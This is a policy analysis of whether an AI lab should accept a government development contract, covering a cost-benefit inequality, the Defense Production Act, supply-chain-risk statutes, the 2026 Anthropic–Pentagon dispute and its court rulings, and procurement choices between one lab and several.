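The argument is easier to test as an inequality. Let S be what signing costs the lab, after subtracting whatever the government pays it. Let H be the harm that coercion would do to the lab, p the chance of coercion if it refuses, and q the chance of coercion if it signs. Refusing costs the lab pH on average. Signing costs S for certain, plus qH on average. Signing is therefore the cheaper choice when S + qH is less than pH, or:

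S < (p − q)H

As an invented example, suppose that signing costs a lab $4 billion, coercion would cost it $20 billion, and the chance of coercion is 40% if it refuses and 10% if it signs. Signing then reduces the risk by 30 percentage points, which is worth $6 billion, so the lab should sign. If the chance of coercion after signing is 30% instead, the protection is worth only $2 billion, half of what signing costs. The lab breaks even if the chance of coercion after signing is 20%.

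Warnings like Karp's are about p, the likelihood of coercion, and H, the harm it would do. Even if they establish that coercion is likely and would be ruinous, they don't establish that signing makes it less likely. If q equals p, the right side of the inequality is zero however large H is.

A very large H can make up for a small gap between the two probabilities. With q at 30%, signing would still pay if coercion cost the lab more than $40 billion, and a founder who sees nationalization as the end of the company might put the cost far higher. But the lab would then be relying on a ten-point gap, and nobody can estimate either probability to within ten points.

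The formula also assumes that coercion would do the same harm whether or not the lab had signed. It could do more harm to a contractor, because the government might already have a copy of the model, inspectors in the building and a list of every cleared employee. If coercion cost a contractor $30 billion instead of $20 billion, the protection would be worth $2 billion rather than $4 billion, even at a q of 20%.

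Part of S is not money, because a safety-focused lab that signs gives up control of its training schedule and any say over how officials deploy their copy of the model.

The IAPS forecasts don't estimate p, the risk of coercion for a particular lab that has just refused an offer. The workshop's figures of 3% for legal compulsion and 4% for nationalization are the chances that the first AIR-10 system comes from a government project of that kind. They cover every lab, including those that never receive an offer. They also leave out milder measures that involve no government AI project, such as cutting off a company's federal sales. For a lab that refuses, p could be many times higher than the combined 7%.

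### Priority orders, and whether they can impose new terms

The main law for compelling a lab is the Defense Production Act. Title I lets the president require a company to accept and perform contracts he considers necessary for national defense, and to put them ahead of its other work. Agencies use this power routinely by attaching a priority rating to ordinary orders for things the supplier already sells. Willfully refusing a rated order is a crime, though the maximum fine is only $10,000, with up to a year in prison for individuals. The Act also protects a company from damages for harm caused by obeying an order, which makes H somewhat smaller.

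Orders to companies that are still negotiating are rarer. In March 2020 President Trump directed his health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators. GM was already working with a ventilator maker to produce them. Trump said the government's talks with GM had been productive but that the pandemic was too urgent to wait for normal contracting. GM received the order despite cooperating, but the order did it little harm, and the government paid it about $490 million for 30,000 ventilators.

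No court has decided whether the Act can force an AI lab to drop its limits on how customers use a model. An official could argue that it can, because the text lets the president require "acceptance" of a contract and doesn't say that the contract must be on the seller's terms. The lab could cite the Commerce Department's rules for rated orders, which let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't supply. The lab could argue that its usage limits are among its regular terms, and that a model retrained to remove its refusals would be a new product. The official could answer that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery, and that a lab that has already relaxed its usage policy for one customer has no fixed terms.

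The same rules would give a lab a better defense against an order for a system it has built only for its own use, because a supplier may reject an order for such an item if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. A lab that keeps its most advanced model in-house could use this defense, but a lab that had signed a contract to develop that model for the government would soon lose it, because it would have become a supplier of that product. A priority order for more of the same work would then be an ordinary use of the Act. For this one tool, q could be higher than p, which would make the right side of the inequality negative. The contract would then expose the lab to the coercion it was meant to prevent.

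The priority power expires unless Congress renews it. The 2018 renewal ran until September 30, 2025. Pentagon officials treated the power as available when they raised it with Anthropic in February 2026, but anyone relying on it at the end of that year would have to check that Congress had extended it again. A development project lasting several years would probably run past at least one expiry date.

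Outright seizure would be harder for the government. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, so the nationalization Karp predicts would probably need a new law.

### Two statutes for shutting a supplier out

The government can also hurt a lab by barring its products from government work. Two statutes let the defense secretary do this by finding that a supplier poses a supply chain risk. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, to keep foreign agents from planting faulty or malicious parts in military computer systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Pentagon used both against Anthropic, and the difference in their wording strongly affected the outcome.

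| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a covered technology product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
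| Result | Anthropic won, August 27, 2026 | Anthropic lost 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

In both cases the Pentagon had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Neither statute lets the government take a model or make a lab build one. The statutes also give the government leverage only over a company that has government business to lose, or whose customers do.

### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

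Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then cleared it to support top-secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to integrate AI across the department.

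Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

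That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's new AI platform, and the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic replace all its limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

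On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors, that none of them had raised such concerns, and that none would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

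Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off Claude the same day.

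Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei new contract language. He told Amodei, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the 2018 law sends a company that wants to fight an exclusion straight to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). On March 26, Judge Lin blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the § 3252 designation. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's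 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### A win in California and a loss in Washington

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond before acting. She also held that § 3252 covers hidden sabotage by hostile parties, not a supplier that argues openly about contract terms.

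The Pentagon's own paperwork damaged its case. The whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael finished one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was also the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote it himself. He warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude mid-operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't reach, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the government stopped defending the claim. That left the possibility that a future version would arrive with hidden flaws, a risk Lin thought applied equally to many other technology vendors.

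The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, in No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it under § 4713. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

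Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded from the neighboring words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" that "otherwise manipulate" covers only deceptive or subversive acts. According to MeriTalk, she wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The rulings are consistent on the statutes, since each court was reading a different definition, but they are harder to reconcile on the facts. Lin found that the government acted because Anthropic had criticized it in public. The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and the exclusion, because the Pentagon had tolerated that advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused a contract term. The evidence supports parts of both accounts. Anthropic's refusal clearly started the dispute, but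 Michael's memo lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for treating it as a risk, which is hard to explain if only the contract mattered.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). As of early December, there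 was no public sign of a decision.

For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude in their other work. The rest of the government can still buy from Anthropic.

### Who sets the limits on a military tool?

The Pentagon has a serious case, because officers who plan an operation around software need to know that it will work and can't stop to ask the vendor. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions, but even one such call could come at a terrible moment. Katsas worried that a critical defense system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

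Some of the evidence for this worry is thin. Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.

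A more basic argument is that Congress and elected officials should set the limits on what the military may do, because voters can replace them and nobody elected Anthropic. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. It objects to a critical supplier that takes the business and keeps control over lawful military uses. A lab hoping to lead a government project should expect to face this argument, and many officials in both parties would agree with it.

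Anthropic responds that it never hid anything, since the two limits were in its policy while the Pentagon was vetting and praising it. The department could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. Amodei said publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. On this view, Anthropic was declining to sell its product for two purposes, as suppliers do in ordinary commerce, and the government responded with a law meant to guard against sabotage.

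A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Karp also said there was "never a sense" that the products would be used for domestic surveillance (Mathews, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products*). If that is true, the two limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and it objected mostly to letting a supplier set them. Anthropic cared about the two uses themselves, since it had given way on most of its other restrictions.

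The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Lin said the Pentagon was free to do so. It is a much weaker justification for Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized that order. The argument gives more support to the narrower exclusion under § 4713, because the Pentagon also receives Claude through other companies' products, and canceling its own agreement would not have removed Claude from those.

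### The terms that rivals signed

Other labs accepted the Pentagon's clause. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to it for classified work by late February. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the contract lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes but also refers to existing laws and policies on surveillance and on human control of weapons. It also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software and keep cleared staff involved.

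Amodei told Anthropic employees in a memo that the "safety layer" in the OpenAI deal was "safety theater". He was judging a competitor on a bad day, but the two companies' positions did differ. OpenAI's contract limits rely heavily on existing law and policy, so the government could loosen some of them by changing a policy. Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to uses the law allowed.

The Pentagon did not designate the labs that accepted its terms, which is the best evidence in the episode that cooperation protects a company. Anthropic was penalized for refusing, and the competitors that agreed got the work. A finding by Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California complicates this comparison. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, and Lin took this as a concession that the company could not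 have escaped the measures just by accepting the terms on February 27. But the government made that argument in court months later, and Michael was still trying to close a deal in March. It seems more likely that Anthropic would have kept its contract if it had quietly accepted the clause in January.

### Early agreement or continued agreement

Anthropic's experience is therefore evidence that accepting the government's latest demand protects a lab, not that signing early does. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic had the clearance, the agreement and good reviews from its government users, but these gave it little protection when the department asked for new terms a few months later. A lab that signs to avoid coercion has to keep agreeing each time the government asks for more, so its S is what it gives up in the first contract plus what it gives up in every later concession. Those concessions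 may add little for a lab with few objections to military work, but they could make up most of S for a safety-focused lab, which can't know what they will be when it signs.

The government can also change the terms without negotiating. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), a presidential memo in June 2026 required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on. The same month, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight. A contract with one agency gives a lab no protection against orders like these from other parts of the government.

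The D.C. Circuit's ruling raises q further, at least until the full court acts. If training a model to refuse certain tasks is "manipulation", then nearly every frontier lab manipulates its models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the court relied partly on the company's having trained the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. A contractor building a new system could do both every day. The National Law Review suggests that on this reading the government could designate even an ordinary software company because the company can cut off customers who don't pay.

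Refusing harmed Anthropic less than it had feared. The company told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. But the courts stopped the broadest measures within a month, and Anthropic grew quickly and had a record stock market debut even though the § 4713 exclusion stayed in force throughout. Anthropic did lose most of its classified work for the Pentagon, which by September had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, Constantin reported.

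Anthropic's best protection may have been its model, Claude Mythos. In April, a few weeks after the ban, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on the model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it. A lab whose model the government badly wants has some protection from exclusion, whether or not it signs a contract. But wanting the model that badly could also tempt officials to take it by force.

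### A sole contractor is harder to drop

The Anthropic dispute was about the use of existing models. Even the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act was meant to obtain an existing service without Anthropic's limits on its use. The dispute is therefore not direct evidence of what officials would do to a lab that refused a development contract, which is what p measures.

Anthropic was also one of several suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei so in person, and the department then replaced Claude in most of its classified uses in about six months. Excluding the only company building a government system would be far more disruptive, because the work would stop until a replacement took over. Officials would have good reason to settle a dispute over safety limits quietly, and a sole contractor could get terms that Anthropic could not.

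If talks broke down anyway, officials would be much less likely to drop the contractor than to compel it to continue. They could readily use a priority order, and the lab would by then be an established supplier of what they wanted. They might also demand the model weights under the contract and give them to another company. A single contractor would thus be at less risk of a ban, which Anthropic suffered, and at more risk of compulsion, which Anthropic was only threatened with.

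For a lab deciding today, the argument from fear looks weak as a reason to volunteer. The government has not offered anyone a development contract, so there is nothing yet to refuse, and a lab that comes forward first takes on all of S for an uncertain reduction in risk. The argument would be more persuasive if officials made a firm offer, named the measures they would take after a refusal, and accepted written limits on later changes to the terms. Without those limits, the government could withdraw the protection the lab gained by signing the next time they disagreed.

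## Should the government pick one lab when several are competitive?

An agency that wanted to make a firm offer would first have to choose a lab while several were close to the frontier. Officials generally dislike picking winners, and here they could easily pick the wrong one. But hiring one company has practical advantages over organizing several.

### What one contractor makes easier

A single lab would be responsible for the whole project. If the model failed a test or someone stole the weights, the agency would know whose contract to enforce. If one lab prepared the training data and another ran the training, each could blame the other for a dangerous model, and officials would struggle to tell which was right.

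Two labs building one model would also have to show each other their training methods, which are among the most valuable things they own, while still competing for customers. Before training began, they would need to agree on whose code to use, who would own the improvements, and what each could use in its own products. According to *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, two workshop participants thought that rivalry might keep companies from working together effectively, and one thought that a consortium would be especially complicated to set up if AIR-10 were close.

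A frontier lab could start quickly because it already has the staff, code and computing power. Four of the same participants thought government laboratories were far behind the industry, especially in talent. The government would have trouble hiring the people to catch up, since ordinary federal salaries stop a little below $200,000 a year. A contract lets it use a private lab's workforce without buying the company.

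The faster start is probably the best of these reasons, at least for officials who expect AIR-10 within a few years. Clear responsibility is worth less than it seems, because there is no second contractor for comparison. If the only contractor says that a stage needs another four months, officials can't easily tell whether the work is hard or the company is slow.

### How often the lead changes hands

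Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its 2026 table lists the record-setting models in two series, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. Merging the two series by date shows which company held the overall record at any time. OpenAI held it from March 2023 until Anthropic took it in February 2024.

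| Company with the top score | From | Days held |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 9, 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 200 |
| Google | March 31, 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 18, 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | 84 by September 1 |

The leading company changed nine times in a little over 27 months, or about once every three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. That count is by model, so it includes times when one OpenAI model replaced another, which would not be a problem for an agency that had hired OpenAI.

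Nine months is an assumption about how long the government would take to award the contract. NASA took under six months to choose a lunar lander company in 2021, and the Pentagon took 15 months to choose a cloud company in 2019.

The lead changed about three times in the time one award takes, but it kept returning to OpenAI, which held the record on 80% of the days between February 29, 2024, and June 9, 2026. Suppose an agency chose whichever company was ahead when it asked for bids, and signed nine months later. On about 60% of the possible starting dates in this period, the chosen company would also have held the record on the day of signing, and it would always have been OpenAI. On the other 40%, the agency would have signed with a company that no longer held the record.

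Losing the record can also matter very little. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, or about three weeks of progress at that rate. The uncertainty in each score is several times larger than that gap. In another Epoch AI table, Fable 5 scores slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, which would remove the last change of record holder and leave eight. An agency that chose the wrong lab of the two would have lost a few weeks of progress at most.

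The government could do much worse by hiring a lab that then fell behind. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which scored only one point below the record. By early April 2025, after Meta released Llama 4, Meta's best score was more than 11 points below the record, or about ten months of progress. An agency that opened a competition in July 2024 and signed with Meta the following April would have started work with a contractor that far behind. It could not have predicted this from the July 2024 scores.

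Benchmark rank is also a poor measure of whether a lab can run a national project. The index covers only models Epoch has been able to test, and a lab may have a better one in-house. The scores also don't measure how well a company protects its weights, whether it reports bad news promptly, or whether it has enough chips to finish a much larger training run. An agency might sensibly choose the second-ranked lab for any of these reasons, but it would then have to defend that choice against a legal challenge from the first-ranked lab.

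### The rules for choosing a contractor

Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, an agency must normally hold a full and open competition. It publishes what it wants and how it will judge the offers, and any responsible company may bid. The law allows exceptions if the agency justifies them in writing. Four could apply to an AI project:

- Only one responsible company can do the work. This is hard to claim when several labs trade the record, but the law does treat a unique research proposal that a company submits unasked as available only from that company.
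- The need is so urgent that delay would seriously harm the government. The agency must still ask as many companies as is practical, and the contract normally can't run for more than a year.
- Advertising the work would compromise national security. Here too the agency must ask as many companies as it can.
- The head of the agency decides that skipping competition is in the public interest, and tells Congress at least 30 days before signing.

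An award made this way, to one company without open competition, is a sole-source award. The public-interest exception seems to fit best, because the agency wouldn't have to claim that the other labs are incapable. But a cabinet secretary would have to sign the decision, and the losing labs would have a month to lobby against it.

A lab that won the first training run would have a good chance of getting the next one without competing for it. An agency may treat the original developer of a highly specialized system as the only source for more work on it if switching would waste a lot of money or cause unacceptable delay.

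Defense officials can avoid much of this law with an **other transaction agreement**, a kind of deal that Congress authorized for research and prototypes. The Pentagon must still use competition as far as practicable. If it does, it can give the same company a production deal for a successful prototype without a new competition. But officials have to follow the rules for these deals. In 2018 the Pentagon gave REAN Cloud, a small technology firm, a follow-on production deal worth up to $950 million, which it soon cut to $65 million. Oracle objected, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found the deal improper because the original agreement had not provided for follow-on production and REAN had not finished the prototype.

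A losing bidder can challenge an ordinary contract award in a bid protest, usually at GAO first. If the bidder files promptly after the award, work stops automatically while GAO decides, which can take up to 100 days. The agency can let work continue if it shows that the work is urgent or that continuing is in the government's best interests. The loser can then sue in the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge may halt the work again. GAO reviews other transaction agreements much more narrowly, and judges on the court have disagreed about when they can review them.

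An agency in a hurry would probably try an other transaction agreement first. That could avoid months of bid protests, but a lab that lost such a large contract would surely look for a court willing to hear its challenge.

### JEDI and the lunar lander

The Pentagon's Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract is the standard example of a single award going wrong. In July 2018 the Pentagon asked for bids on a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over as many as ten years. It wanted one company, mainly because it thought several would add cost, complexity and security risk, which is close to the argument for a single AI contractor. Oracle challenged the decision to use one company before the Pentagon had picked a winner. A judge found that the Pentagon had misapplied the law that restricts large single awards, but Oracle lost because it couldn't meet one of the contract's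 minimum requirements.

Microsoft won the contract on October 25, 2019. Amazon sued the next month, arguing that the Pentagon had misjudged the bids and that President Trump had interfered out of hostility to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. In February 2020 a judge stopped the work, finding that Amazon was likely to show that officials had made an error in assessing Microsoft's storage. The Pentagon reconsidered and chose Microsoft again that September. In April 2021 the court refused to dismiss the interference claim, and on July 6 the Pentagon canceled the contract, saying that its needs had changed.

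The successor went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle on December 7, 2022, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. That was more than four years after the Pentagon first asked for bids, a longer period than the table of AI leaders above covers.

NASA did better with one winner. In April 2020 it paid three companies a total of $967 million to begin designing landers to carry astronauts to the Moon. It hoped to keep two companies for the next stage, but Congress provided $850 million for landers in the 2021 budget, about a quarter of what NASA had requested. In April 2021, NASA chose SpaceX alone for $2.89 billion. Blue Origin had bid about $6 billion and Dynetics about $9 billion.

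Both losing bidders protested, and GAO rejected their complaints on July 30. Blue Origin sued and lost on November 4. NASA's administrator said the litigation had delayed the program by almost seven months. The contract survived partly because the announcement had let NASA make one award or several, and partly because SpaceX's price was much lower.

NASA still wanted a second company, and on May 19, 2023, it awarded Blue Origin $3.4 billion for another lander. In October 2025, the acting administrator, Sean Duffy, said SpaceX was behind schedule and announced that he would reopen the contract for the first landing to competition. He could make that threat because NASA had been paying Blue Origin for two years.

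In both cases the government eventually returned to more than one supplier, and only one of the two single awards survived. The lander is the closer analogy to a single-contractor AI project, since NASA was paying for something that didn't exist yet, while JEDI bought a service that several companies already sold. An AI agency could hope for a delay as short as NASA's seven months, though it may not get a bidder with half the price of its nearest rival. It should also expect a claim like Amazon's, because the president's order against Anthropic would give the company reason to suspect interference even if it lost a competition fairly.

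A second award would be less useful in AI if it came two years late. A lander company can keep working on its design while it waits, but in two years a lab left out of the first round could fall too far behind to catch up, or could build AIR-10 on its own before the contractor did.

### Four awards at once

In July 2025, the Pentagon bought frontier AI from four labs instead of choosing one. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The office called its approach "commercial-first" and said it wanted to draw on the best American AI talent for military problems.

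The awards bought only prototypes, but they involved closer collaboration than a software license would. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The prototypes covered warfighting, intelligence, logistics and automated decision-making, and all four agreements provided for the company and the military to exchange information. Officials could therefore learn from four labs at once, which would be harder if they had hired one lab and offended the others.

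The Pentagon went further on May 1, 2026, when it announced agreements with eight companies, this time without Anthropic, to put AI on its classified networks. According to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), the department wanted several vendors partly to avoid being locked in to one. The office behind the 2025 awards is now called the Superintelligence Office, and its head, Cameron Stanley, talks of moving from prototypes to "sovereign superintelligence", but existing programs and partnerships continue (UA.News, *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*).

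The government can easily hire several labs when the contracts are cheap. The four ceilings add up to $800 million, and the Pentagon was not paying to train four frontier models. A development contract would have to cover some or all of that training cost, and hiring two labs could nearly double it. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a technology think tank, still recommended parallel projects in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. It argued that AGI, unlike the space race, "is not a pure hardware game", so the country could support more than one attempt. Several attempts would raise the chance that one succeeds. But SCSP is too optimistic about affordability, because each attempt would need its own chips, power and scarce researchers. The Pentagon's existing contracts suggest that it prefers to hire several AI companies when it can afford to, but they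 don't show what it would do if it could afford only one.

### Would the losers' staff join the winner?

One workshop participant suggested that the chosen contractor could hire talent from the other labs. If so, picking the second-best lab would matter less, because the best people would end up there anyway.

Nothing in the contract would make them come. The other labs would still be in business and would still want to build AIR-10, unless the government restricted them. They would match the contractor's offers for anyone important. Salaries in this field are already very high: in 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Equity adds to the price, since a researcher who leaves usually gives up shares that haven't vested yet. If the contractor wanted 200 people who would each forfeit $10 million in shares, it would have to find $2 billion before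 paying anyone a salary. (These are invented figures, but not wild ones.)

The government might not cover all of this pay. Under contracts that reimburse a company's costs, federal law caps reimbursement for each employee's pay at $646,000 for 2024. The company can pay the rest itself, and agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. A fixed-price contract or an "other transaction" agreement could avoid the cap. The pay problem can therefore be solved if officials are willing to defend eight-figure packages before Congress.

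Security clearances could be a worse obstacle. In early 2025 the government took around eight months to process a typical top-secret clearance. Normally only US citizens can get one, though noncitizens with rare skills may get limited access to less sensitive material. Many top AI researchers would be ineligible. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that slightly more of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China than in the United States. Some of them have since become citizens, so this overstates the number the project would lose. The contractor could also keep much of the algorithmic work unclassified and clear only the people who handle the weights or military uses, but the government would be less likely to accept this arrangement if it were very worried about spies.

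Some researchers would refuse to take part on principle. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to use machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) uses Maven as its example of tension between a company's staff and its management over defense work. Attitudes have changed since then, and Google now works on classified networks. Still, OpenAI and Google employees supported their rival Anthropic in court in June 2026, warning of the risks of lethal weapons that operate without human oversight, according to *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026). They didn't say they would refuse all government work. Some of them might join a civilian project with limits on weapons, but probably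 not a Pentagon project without such limits.

California law makes it easier for staff to move between labs because it voids agreements not to work for a competitor. The contractor could therefore gain some excellent people and their skills, but trade-secret law would still bar them from bringing their old labs' code, data or unpublished methods.

Hiring would therefore help the contractor only a little, over a year or two, and most of the hires would be citizens willing to work for the government. It wouldn't make up for choosing a weak lab. If the contractor did hire most of its rivals' best researchers, the government would have created the leading lab when it had only meant to choose it. This would also give one company political power.

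### The readiest bidder may win

A careful lab might want the contract to gain some influence over precautions, but the agency decides who gets it. Other things being equal, an agency will prefer the lab that accepts its terms with the least argument. This preference matters more when the labs are closer in ability. Officials would put up with demands from a lab that was two years ahead, but if four labs are within a few months of one another, a lab that asks for a slower schedule or a limit on military use gives officials an easy reason to choose another.

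The Pentagon's break with Anthropic fits this pattern, since the work went to labs that accepted the Pentagon's terms. thezvi argued in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* that OpenAI had apparently accepted language that Anthropic had rejected as meaningless. On thezvi's reading, OpenAI thought any use that crossed its red lines was already illegal, and did not think it was its place to judge whether a use was legal.

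The Pentagon may also want a model that refuses less. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document that the government released. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that the clause came from a draft and that they removed it before signing. The government's lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement a few hours later. Either way, the Pentagon wanted the clause at some point. If OpenAI's account is right, a lab can reject one of the Pentagon's terms and still keep the work, at least if it does so early and quietly.

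This evidence doesn't justify calling OpenAI careless. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* states a limit on deliberate surveillance of Americans and the company's hope of opening a path for other labs. Whether a lab accepts every lawful military use also doesn't establish how carefully it trains its models. A development contract would test labs' caution in training more directly, because they would compete on how soon they could deliver.

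That kind of competition favors optimists even if every bidder is honest. Suppose the model needs six months of safety testing, but each lab has to guess, and their guesses are spread evenly between three and nine months, so the average guess is correct. If the agency takes the shortest schedule on offer, the winning guess will average five months with two bidders and a little over four months with four. Economists call this the winner's curse. Usually the winner suffers the consequences of its own mistake, but here much of the harm from too little testing would fall on the public. A sole-source award to a lab chosen for other reasons would avoid this, but there would be no competition.

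### Could officials score bids on safety?

An agency can announce that safety will count for at least as much as capability, rather than taking the cheapest or fastest offer. When NASA chose its lander, it weighed technical approach, price and management, and SpaceX, which won the contract, received the best management rating. An AI agency could compare how each lab's existing models behave in government-run tests, how often outsiders have broken into its systems, how promptly it disclosed past incidents, and how many people it would assign to safety work. Bidders would then have a reason to be careful, and a safety-focused lab might win because of its safety practices.

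A minimum safety standard would work better than a safety score. If safety counts for 30% of the total, a lab with weak testing can make up for it with a faster schedule, which it couldn't do if the agency required every bidder to pass certain tests. JEDI provides some support for this approach, because the courts upheld the minimum requirement that Oracle had failed to meet even though they found fault with other parts of the competition. An agency could also set the length of the safety testing, so that no bidder could win by promising shorter tests.

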